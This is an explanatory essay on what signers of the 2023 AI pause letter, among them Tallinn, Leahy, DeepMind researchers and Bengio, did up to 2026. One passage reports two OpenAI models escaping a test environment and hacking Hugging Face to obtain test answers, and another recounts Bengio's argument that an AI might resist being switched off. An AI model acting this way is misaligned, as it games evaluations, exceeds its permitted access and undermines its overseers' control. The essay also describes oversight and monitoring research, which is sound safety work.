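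Stability AI kept releasing models during the pause window, all of them small by the letter's standard. In April 2023 it published StableLM, a pair of language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and in July it released a new version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Even on the generous assumption that the larger StableLM model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, the rough method used for Grok-1 gives about 6.6 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the estimate for GPT-4. Image generators are hard to compare with GPT-4 by ability, but those of 2023 also needed far less compute.

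Mostaque therefore broke none of the letter's terms, and any complaint about him has to concern which companies the pause would have restricted. It would have held OpenAI at GPT-4 and left Stability free to release everything it was working on. He appealed for commercial priorities to be set aside, but his own company would have given up nothing. Mostaque said the pause would be "for the good of everyone", which may be true but doesn't answer that complaint. The advantage to Stability was probably modest, though, because it was known for pictures rather than text and was a long way behind GPT-4.

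Mostaque resigned on 22 March 2024, exactly a year after the date on the letter, and also left the company's board. Fortune (2024) reported that he had quarrelled with investors and that many senior staff had already gone, so his departure is not evidence that he had come to think the work was too dangerous. He said that he would now work on the concentration of power in AI, and he then founded Intelligent Internet, which develops openly available models.

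That aim suggests a motive for signing that the strategic reading leaves out. Someone who fears that a few companies will control AI has reason to want the leaders held back, whether or not he profits from it, and to keep building models himself. But he stated the aim a year after signing, so he may not have had it in mind in March 2023. It is also in some tension with the letter's concern about losing control, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

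### Connor Leahy, Conjecture and ControlAI

Leahy had done more than most signers to spread large language models. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, and release the result for free. In June 2021 the group released GPT-J-6B, the largest openly available model of its kind at the time, and in February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters.

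The following month Leahy started Conjecture in London with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. It was a for-profit company for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022), the investors included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tallinn also invested.

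Leahy defended running an AI company while calling for a halt on the grounds that Conjecture was building a different kind of AI. Its main research idea, cognitive emulation, was to build software that reasons in steps a person can follow, so that users know what it can and cannot do. Leahy wanted this to replace the usual approach of training ever-larger models and then finding out how they behave. Conjecture's stated mission was to scale up practical alignment research, and the pause letter asked for more work of that kind.

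Conjecture never became a frontier lab, and nothing it is known to have built came near GPT-4. In 2022 it was fair to worry that it would follow Anthropic, which also began as the safer alternative. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and within a few years they were training some of the most powerful models in the world. A company with venture investors eventually has to sell something, and the easiest thing for an AI company to sell is a more capable model.

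Leahy, who remained Conjecture's chief executive throughout, also took a stricter public position after signing the letter. He signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and around the British government's AI summit that November he worked with ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, to press governments for a pause on artificial general intelligence. He and four colleagues later published *The Compendium*, which collects the arguments for taking the danger seriously.

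In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had been advising, as its US director. ControlAI argues in *Superintelligent AI* that banning the development of superintelligent AI would prevent the risk of extinction. The pause letter had not asked for a ban on any kind of system.

Leahy gave up building AI to campaign against the most dangerous form of it, which put him closer to the abstention reading than he had been in 2023. This is stronger evidence of his sincerity if Conjecture was thriving than if it was closing anyway, because he would have given up more. But he had already been campaigning for more than two years by then, so needing a new job was not his reason for taking up the cause.

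### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Of the signers, Tallinn came closest to financing what the letter opposed. After selling Skype in 2009, he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, puts the number at nearly 180, including about half a dozen labs doing basic AI research. He was an early backer of DeepMind, and SCAI's conference profile *Jaan TALLINN* records that he was also one of the company's directors.

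He invested because he thought AI was dangerous. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor, meaning that a lab would behave better if its investors were worried about AI than if they only wanted a return. He also hoped to have a say in organisations that might take too much risk.

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. Semafor reported that he contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, while Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reported that Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn. At the time, Tallinn was glad to see a lab focused on safety, but he also thought, "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could speed up the race. He didn't take a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher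 he trusted.

Tallinn wanted the labs he had funded to sign the pause letter, but Anthropic and others did not. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. A month after the letter came out, Tallinn said that "Plan A failed" and complained about people who were worried in private but avoided acting in public. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful of the labs, and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it worked on safety. But he was no longer sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing this work.

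#### Why invest in something you want stopped?

Tallinn has said that people often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him. He answered at some length in an online discussion before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, describing his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons:

1. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors without him.
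2. The richer he is, the more he can give away.
3. His giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his AI shares are worth most.

Tallinn's first reason is plausible, since Google had put $300 million into Anthropic by the spring of 2023, and FTX had bought $500 million of shares before that. He conceded that having investors known to care about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. If so, he gave the company something that an ordinary venture fund could not have.

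But this reason undercuts the one he gave in 2023. If Anthropic would have developed in much the same way whoever funded it, then replacing careless investors with careful ones changed very little at Anthropic, and the main difference is where the profits go. He can then justify his investment as a way to raise money for safety, but no longer as a way to steer a lab.

Tallinn also called his critics' complaint fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, under which people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. On that theory, worried investors who each think "they will get the money anyway" may together create a lab that would otherwise have started later or smaller. The same objection applies to Musk's claim that AI will happen with or without him, but Musk did not acknowledge it.

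He mentioned the computer scientist Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that he had not relied on that theory, and doubted that one person's decisions are linked closely enough to other people's for it to matter. He had declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour. These ordinary moral reasons hold even if Anthropic could have quickly replaced his money.

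Tallinn admitted that he had also worried about signalling approval, and had discussed it at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings had first persuaded him that AI was dangerous. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. His public doubts about whether Anthropic should be doing its work at all suggest that any bias from owning shares did not stop him from criticising the company.

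#### The money and what he did with it

Tallinn acknowledged a practical flaw in the plan to give away the proceeds. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI arrived soon, the money might come too late to be useful.

Tallinn's giving grew nonetheless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he said its published list left out about half of his giving. His grant priorities included ways to restrain AI developers, such as legal liability, certified data centres, limits on the speed of training and a global off-switch. One critic thought most of these were too complicated to put real pressure on the companies. Tallinn also sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

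Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the company's value at around $1.1 trillion the next day. Ten days after the IPO, Forbes.kz reported that Anthropic had made Tallinn a billionaire, although Semafor had already called him one in 2023. At that valuation, a 0.1% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $1.1 billion, roughly 27 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2024. Even a small stake could pay for far more safety work than Tallinn had supported before.

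Tallinn's demands had become stricter too. In a BBC interview reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026), he called for a halt to AI training and said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI did not stay under human control. He was most alarmed by AI helping to build more AI. He would let people keep using existing models during a moratorium, as FLI had proposed in 2023.

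In April 2023 Tallinn thought a cap on training compute was the best thing governments could do. In the week of the BBC interview, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047. A cap at that level would have allowed most of those models, while a halt to training would have blocked them.

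Tallinn also told the BBC that the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction when it stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. His support for that decision is better evidence of sincerity than a general call for a moratorium. A halt that bound every company could protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and Dina noted that some critics see big developers' appeals for rules as a way to protect such leads. Blocking one Anthropic model hurts Anthropic and helps its competitors, yet Tallinn approved of it within weeks of the flotation.

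### How the three cases compare

| | Mostaque | Leahy | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the letter's text cover the activity? | No. Stability's models were far below GPT-4 | No. It asked for more safety research | Not the investing, but it did address the lab he part-owned |
| Did he gain? | Possibly, if the larger labs had paused | Little, as far as is known | Yes, a great deal, because the labs did not stop |
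| Did his conduct change after signing? | He left after business troubles and went on building AI | He campaigned, then left his company for ControlAI | He asked for more and gave more, but remained an investor |

The letter's text gives little basis for distinguishing the three signers. Even Anthropic is not known to have exceeded the limit during the pause window, since Claude 2 appears to have stayed well below it. A critic who calls any of the three inconsistent has to rely on what that signer believed about the danger, as the abstention reading does. On that reading, Tallinn's conduct is the hardest to defend, because he said in 2023 that perhaps nobody should be doing this work and still owned part of a company doing it in 2026.

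The strategic reading applies only to signers who would have profited from a pause. Mostaque fits that description better than Leahy, though there is no sign that he used the letter to catch up with OpenAI. Tallinn is harder to classify because his financial interest changed. In March 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, so a pause at the level of GPT-4 might have helped it catch up, much as it might have helped Musk. By late 2026 Anthropic was at the front, and investors were paying for growth that a long halt to training would put in doubt. Tallinn supported a halt both times, so his financial interest is unlikely to explain his view.

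Leahy changed his own work the most. Tallinn gained the most from the race he wanted to end, and his defence depends on what he does with that gain. Early shareholders often have to wait some months after a company goes public before they can sell, but he can no longer expect his Anthropic shares to stay locked up indefinitely. If he expects catastrophe within a few years, his argument for investing gives him a strong reason to sell as soon as he can and spend the money quickly.

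## Researchers who signed and stayed at AI labs

Employees of AI labs who signed the pause letter were asking their own employers to halt their most important project. The labs carried on, and at least four people who had signed while at Google or Meta were still at the same company in 2026. Several other signers, who had been students or had worked elsewhere in 2023, had joined a frontier lab by then.

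### Three DeepMind researchers

The best-known lab employees to sign were Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind (later Google DeepMind). All three were among the first 25 names in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a repost of the early list, and FLI said it had directly checked the names near the top. They had worked together on a 2022 paper about how a model can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one.

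Krakovna's position was unusual because she had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In FLI's short profile *Victoria Krakovna*, she says she became convinced in graduate school that AI safety mattered. That led her to help start FLI, whose events drew her thesis towards machine learning. She worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at DeepMind, and in the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin* she discussed what her team thought of the arguments that AGI would end in disaster. She already held both roles when the letter came out, so she did not change course by staying at DeepMind.

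Two months later Krakovna signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and her employer, Google DeepMind, also signed it, as Time reported, but none of them had signed the pause letter in March.

Her research since then has included tests for dangerous abilities in Google's models, such as deceiving people, hacking and getting round human oversight. In July 2026 she was still a research scientist at Google.

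Kenton has risen from senior research scientist to head of Google's Amplified Oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily judge unaided. In 2024 he led experiments in which two strong models argued for opposite answers to a question and a weaker model had to pick the right one. The weaker model did better this way than when a single strong model argued for one answer, which might be wrong. Compared with letting the weaker model answer alone, the results were mixed.

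Kumar's later career is unclear. Krakovna and Kenton are on a July 2026 list of AI company employees who signed a statement, but Kumar is not. He may have left Google, signed anonymously, added his name later or disagreed with the statement.

### Other signers at AI companies in 2026

That list is from "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow AI development if necessary. At least nine other people on it are probably also on the early list of pause letter signers.

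| Name | March 2023 | July 2026 | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert O'Callahan | Google, senior staff software engineer | Google, same title | Name, employer and title; he also blogged about signing |
| Gabriel Barbosa Nunes | Meta, senior software engineer | Meta, software engineer | Name and employer |
| János Kramár | No employer given | Google, senior research engineer | Rare name |
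| Charlie Rogers-Smith | No employer given | Anthropic | Rare name |
| Micah Carroll | PhD student, Berkeley | OpenAI, misalignment preparedness | Name and field |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | PhD student, Cambridge | Anthropic | Rare name |
| Joshua Engels | AI engineer, ThirdAI | Google, research scientist | Name and field; probable |
| Nikolaus (Niki) Howe | Student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | Meta, research scientist | Name and field; probable |
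| Alyssa Vance | Data scientist, Blue Rose Research | Anthropic | Name; probable |

An Oxford doctoral student called Michael K. Cohen signed in 2023 and a Michael Cohen at Anthropic signed in 2026, but the name is too common to assume they are the same person. Most of the matched signers were far down the 2023 list, where FLI's early checks were weakest, though O'Callahan's blog post removes the doubt in his case. The search used a list of lab employees, so it could find only signers who were working at labs in 2026 and can't show how many had left.

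Of the signers whose names did not appear with a big AI company, Kramár and Rogers-Smith may already have been at a lab in 2023, and the other five had moved to one by 2026. Some of those five went into safety work. Carroll's job at OpenAI is to prepare for models that act against their makers' wishes. According to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, Engels did his doctorate in the research group of Max Tegmark, FLI's president, before joining Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. Kramár co-wrote a 2026 research post with Engels. The three at Anthropic gave no job title, or only a general one, so it isn't clear whether they work on safety.

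If signing the letter meant committing not to work at AI labs, joining one afterwards is harder to reconcile with that commitment than staying at one. Krakovna already had a job, colleagues and unfinished research when she signed. Someone who signed as a student and later took a job at OpenAI or Anthropic made a new choice, knowing that the labs had not paused. But the letter did not ask anyone to refuse such a job, and a signer who wanted a pause only if everyone paused had no reason to refuse one.

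### The arguments over staying

*Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, which O'Callahan published on 3 April 2023, adds to the interviews by Struckman and Kupiec, who identified none of their interviewees as working at a frontier lab. O'Callahan (2023) wrote that he agreed with the letter and thought its measures would probably do good. He denied signing because he admired Musk or wanted to give any company an advantage.

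He took two objections to a pause seriously. The first was that China might overtake the West, which he thought very unlikely because Western-aligned countries led in training large models, controlled the best chips and had most of the leading researchers. The second was that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so the next giant model would bring a sudden jump in ability. He doubted that this would outweigh the benefits of pausing.

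O'Callahan thought AI might destroy humanity, and he also worried about mass unemployment and malicious use. He would have been "delighted" by a pause but did not expect one. He did not discuss leaving Google. These beliefs make staying easier to defend than it would be for a signer who thought nobody could safely build a more powerful system.

#### Access and influence

Safety researchers often defend working at a lab by saying that the strongest models are there. Kenton's experiments, for example, tested whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, which requires access to a strong model, preferably one whose training the researcher can change. Kenton wrote in 2026 that oversight was a "tractable problem" that needed more research and time.

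Access to the newest models is a weaker reason to work at an AI lab if outsiders can have it too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic's own staff have. If other labs did the same, people could test the newest models without working for the companies that sell them, though they would still have less say than employees over how a lab trains its next model.

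Staff who stay may also be able to influence their employer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz urged lab employees to organise and speak up soon because he expected them to lose leverage over time. A reader replied that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, citing the OpenAI employees who demanded Sam Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023. They succeeded, but nearly all of them had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and a researcher determined to stay would have had much less leverage.

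There is little evidence that the DeepMind signers changed Google's plans. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, less than two months after the signers had publicly asked it to pause such work. The signers may have made later models safer, but outsiders can't know what Google would have done without them.

#### Credibility and useful safety work

Critics of staying argue that respected safety researchers make a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit staff and reassure governments. PauseAI supporters had this kind of complicity in mind when they held up signs telling OpenAI employees to quit. Wei Dai's worry that investing in Anthropic would signal approval and add to the danger also applies to jobs. Some people inside the labs share part of this worry. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, wrote in 2026 that he feared his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe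 much more likely.

The charge about credibility applies less to Krakovna and Kenton than to colleagues who said nothing. Their signatures on the pause letter showed that two of DeepMind's own safety researchers wanted the biggest training runs to stop, which is bad publicity for a lab that wants to seem in control.

Working at a lab doesn't always make people cautious in public. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". She was working for a company that was trying to build such AI, so her comment doesn't settle the question raised by the abstention reading.

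A different complaint is that some safety research speeds up the race. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on this method. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT, whose success set off much of the competition that FLI wanted to stop. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, argued in January 2023 that the research had still done more good than harm, partly because companies had other ways to make chatbots useful.

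This complaint applies to some jobs more than others. A test for hacking ability does not make a model more useful, though a good result may help a company release it. Better oversight is more likely to improve products, because a method that helps people spot a strong model's mistakes can also help a lab train those mistakes away. Engels works partly on post-training, the stage where a lab turns a raw model into something people can use, so his findings could improve both safety and products. The people best placed to make AI safer may therefore also be speeding up its development, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

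### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The organisers invited employees of such companies to sign and let them keep their names off the public list.

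The list had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), on GitHub, includes a copy of the list from that day, with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Of these signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Notebookcheck later reported more than 1,290 signers in *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and the total eventually passed 1,300.

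Most lab employees did not sign. Mowshowitz relayed a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed. But the signers were unusually senior, and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz found Musk's company, SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

The signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might need "the option to buy time". But no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and there was no way to slow everyone down together. So the signers asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

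They did not describe those tools. Seventy of them left comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more openness about what American companies were training and using internally. Dawn Song of Meta wanted any limits to be based on measured risks, because arbitrary thresholds could hold back useful work while missing the real dangers.

A security incident had made the danger more concrete. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

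None of the signers was asking a company to slow down straight away. Their statement included no test for when a slowdown should begin and no promise about their own work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan, "they don't want a pause".

The signers' comments differed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, and the one a limit on training runs would affect most directly. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, also signed. He wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and that it would be prudent to have a way to slow down.

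### Persistence or retreat?

People who signed both the 2023 pause letter and the 2026 statement asked for an immediate halt the first time and, when models were far more powerful, only for the means to slow down. The 2026 text left open whether a slowdown would ever be needed. The change looks like a retreat, and OpenAI's wording makes it look worse. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's suggestion that "at some point" the most advanced labs might need to limit the growth of computing power, and replied, "That point is now." When OpenAI endorsed the new statement three years later, it said only that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would have to pace it.

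But the newer request addresses one reason the older one failed. FLI wanted a verifiable pause by every key actor, and in 2023 nobody had a way to verify one. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said in 2026, "We can't do this unless everyone does." If the labs are in an assurance game, where each would rather stop if it trusted the others to stop, inspection tools could make a pause possible. Someone who still wanted a halt would have good reason to ask for those tools first.

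People who sign a modest request may also want a stronger one. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had gained signatures by choosing "pace" over "pause" and by separating preparation from action. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose name is also on the early pause letter list, criticised the result as "softpedaling". He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that version but expected it to lose many signatures. The wording was cautious enough for more than a thousand people to agree on, so it is very weak evidence of what Krakovna or Kenton wanted.

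In his 2026 comment, Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". If he is the Micah Carroll who signed in 2023, he had come to consider measures that go beyond a six-month pause while working at OpenAI. Kenton wrote that "the option to buy time would be extremely useful" for safety research, which is compatible with wanting a pause now or only later. O'Callahan and Krakovna left no comment in 2026, but the new statement fits O'Callahan's hope in 2023 that governments would start to take AI regulation seriously.

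Signing the 2026 statement also took less courage than signing the pause letter. No frontier lab had backed the letter, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed it. Krakovna's and Kenton's 2023 signatures are still the better evidence that they would accept a halt at their own lab.

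## Signers who turned to public advocacy

Most of the signers who campaigned publicly after March 2023 neither worked at AI labs nor owned AI shares, so nobody can accuse them of doing the work they had asked others to stop. Whether signing changed what they did is harder to judge, because many of them had been warning about AI for years. Yoshua Bengio is the clearest case of change, but he had begun to change his mind before he signed.

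### Bengio's change of direction

Soon after signing, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have done so a year earlier. Since then, AI progress had sped up unexpectedly, and ChatGPT had made companies compete much harder, at the expense of caution and openness. At that point, he worried mainly that people might use AI to manipulate politics and that a few companies or countries might gain too much power. He disagreed with much of what others had written about existential risk and thought harm to people alive today was more tangible.

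Bengio wanted the pause itself as well as the publicity. At FLI's press conference he said "we need to pause", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. He also warned that six months would not be enough and that more ambitious proposals would have to follow.

Bengio made some of those proposals at a US Senate hearing on 25 July, during the period in which the letter had called for a pause. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) explained that he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it could take between a few years and a couple of decades. One of the three dangers that worried him most was losing control of an AI system. A system given almost any goal might infer that it could not reach the goal if it were switched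 off, and so try to stop people from doing that. In the spring he had written mostly about what people might do with AI, so his views continued to change after he signed.

His proposals went well beyond the letter's six-month pause. He wanted licences for companies and people with access to the most capable systems, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a United Nations agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. For very advanced systems that might form goals of their own, he suggested strict rules or a ban until there was clear evidence that they were safe. He also asked governments to pay for a network of independent laboratories, ideally non-profit, to develop defences against AI that had escaped control.

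Before 2023, Bengio did public policy work alongside his research on deep learning. He helped write a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal and sat on the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. AI safety then became his main occupation. In 2025 he gave up the scientific directorship of Mila.

#### The International AI Safety Report

After Britain's AI summit in November 2023, Bengio became chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the known safeguards work. About a hundred experts contributed, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second full report followed in February 2026. In *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, Riehl (2026) credits Bengio with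 chairing that one too.

The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for so many governments to support the project. It also means that Bengio can't use the report to ask for a pause, and nobody can easily trace a law back to it.

His part in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is easier to trace, because he chaired one of the working groups that drafted its safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed that chapter in 2025, so companies that had kept training models in 2023 despite the letter he signed formally agreed to safety procedures he had helped write.

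#### LawZero and its research

LawZero closely resembles the kind of laboratory Bengio had described to the senators. It is a non-profit that developed inside Mila and was incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Bengio launched it publicly that June.

Its main project, Scientist AI, is an attempt to build a powerful system without goals. Developers usually train AI agents by rewarding good results. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this risks producing goals that nobody specified. Their predictor would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Training pushes its answers towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner would give after seeing all the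 data. The researchers also add a context to each statement in the data, so that the system can treat "a politician claimed this" differently from "this is true". They argue that this training would make coordinated deception harder, because the constraints that make the predictor accurate also hinder deception.

One use of the predictor would be to supervise other companies' AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was above a threshold (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The threshold would have to be very low, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The predictor would therefore need to be accurate about rare events, which are the hardest to learn from data.

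Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees cover only goals that arise inside the predictor. Somebody could still build the predictor into an agent, and LawZero's work could then make agents more capable. Some people had a similar worry about Conjecture. The risk seems smaller here because LawZero has no investors who expect a product, but the risk will grow if the research succeeds.

LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. A Gates Foundation grant raised the total above $35 million, according to LawZero. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that LawZero planned to grow to more than 200 staff. On 16 September 2026, the Canadian and German governments promised it a further C$300 million (US$216 million), which LawZero (2026) describes as an upper limit. It will use the money to open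 a Berlin office and secure computing power in Canada.

If it all arrives, the new money will be about six times what LawZero had raised before. LawZero would still be tiny compared with the companies it wants to restrain. At the rate it reported in August 2026, SpaceX spends US$216 million on AI computing about every 30 hours.

The new funding makes LawZero's independence harder to defend. In 2023 Bengio wanted research on defences to be "uncompromised by national or commercial interests", and LawZero has said that its non-profit status protects it from both markets and governments. Riehl quotes Canada's AI minister describing the project as a way to strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". Bengio had always wanted public money for this work, and two governments with somewhat different interests are probably safer funders than one, but neither is neutral in a race between countries.

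#### Bengio's campaign in 2026

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio described recent cyberattacks by AI agents as a preview of losing control in *AI Is at a Turning Point*. He told AFP that AI needed treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). About a week later, he spoke to the UN Security Council.

Bengio's published text of that speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, attacks the conditional reading unusually directly. He told the council that the companies describe themselves as trapped in a race but had chosen to race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He added that nobody should count on them to do so, and asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system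 was safe to train before training it. The pause letter had left open how labs would start again, whereas Bengio wanted them to need permission each time.

In late November, Bengio was still giving interviews about "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). In more than three years he had not taken a job at a frontier lab or softened his position. His case fits well with reading the letter as a warning, though he also plainly wanted labs to stop.

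### Campaigners who carried on

Several other well-known signers did after the letter roughly what they had been doing before it.

| Signer | Before the letter | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep-learning research, with some policy work | International AI Safety Report, LawZero, campaigning | Large |
| Stuart Russell | AI safety research, a book and lectures on the risks | Senate testimony, a new international association | Small |
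| Gary Marcus | Criticism of large language models | Senate testimony, a book on regulating AI | Moderate |
| Max Tegmark | President of FLI | Larger FLI campaigns | Small |
| Tristan Harris | Campaigns about social media, then AI | More AI campaigning, support for lawsuits | Small |
| Marc Rotenberg | Legal complaints about privacy and AI | A complaint against OpenAI | None in method |
| Steve Wozniak | Signed an earlier FLI letter on weapons | Signed FLI's 2025 statement | None |
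| Yuval Noah Harari | Wrote and spoke about AI | A book, signed FLI's 2025 statement | Small |

Marc Rotenberg came closest to trying to enforce the letter. He runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and campaign group in Washington. On 30 March 2023, two days after the letter became public, the group asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate OpenAI and stop it from releasing new commercial versions of GPT-4. FLI's letter had asked for government action, and the FTC already had legal powers over companies.

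In 2009 a privacy group he led had filed a similar complaint with the FTC about Facebook, which settled with the agency two years later. The result of the OpenAI complaint is less certain. In July 2023 journalists reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, partly over false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. The complaint may have contributed, but the agency had plenty of other reasons to look into ChatGPT, and no FTC order stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-4's successors.

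Stuart Russell had founded a research centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016 and published a book on the subject in 2019. He testified to the Senate on the same day as Bengio and asked for a regulator that could take dangerous systems off the market. He later led the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in 2025. He was also one of the outside experts on the panels that gave xAI its low grades.

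Gary Marcus found a larger audience after the letter, though he had already held most of his opinions before it. He had argued for years that large language models were unreliable. In May 2023 he sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing and asked for safety reviews before release, like those for new medicines. In 2024 he published *Taming Silicon Valley*, a book about regulating the industry. Congress did not set up the agency he wanted, and in comments the Future of Life Institute published in September 2023, he said that no major company had even become open about its training data.

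Max Tegmark was already running FLI when the letter came out. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* reports that he later joined Bengio in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI threatens human existence, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. His policy ideas also became more specific. He told Albergotti that chip makers should have to check who their large customers are, and that companies should be liable for serious harm. He thought lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China, because its rulers have their own reasons to fear a company that builds something more powerful than they are.

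On 9 March 2023, nearly three weeks before the letter became public, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma", which spread widely online. Harris's group, the Center for Humane Technology, later advised on a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, brought by a Florida mother whose teenage son had killed himself. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. That is a more concrete result than most signers can show, although other lawsuits and public pressure also played a part. The ban concerned children's safety, not large training runs.

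Steve Wozniak mainly lent his name. He told FLI in September 2023 that developers should be accountable for the harm they cause, and he signed again in 2025, but he did not build an organisation around the issue. Harari did somewhat more. He wrote a newspaper essay on AI with Harris and Raskin the week before the letter came out, and much of his 2024 book *Nexus* is about AI. Everything both men did later was consistent with signing, but it would have been hard for them to do anything inconsistent with it.

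### FLI's verdicts on its own letter

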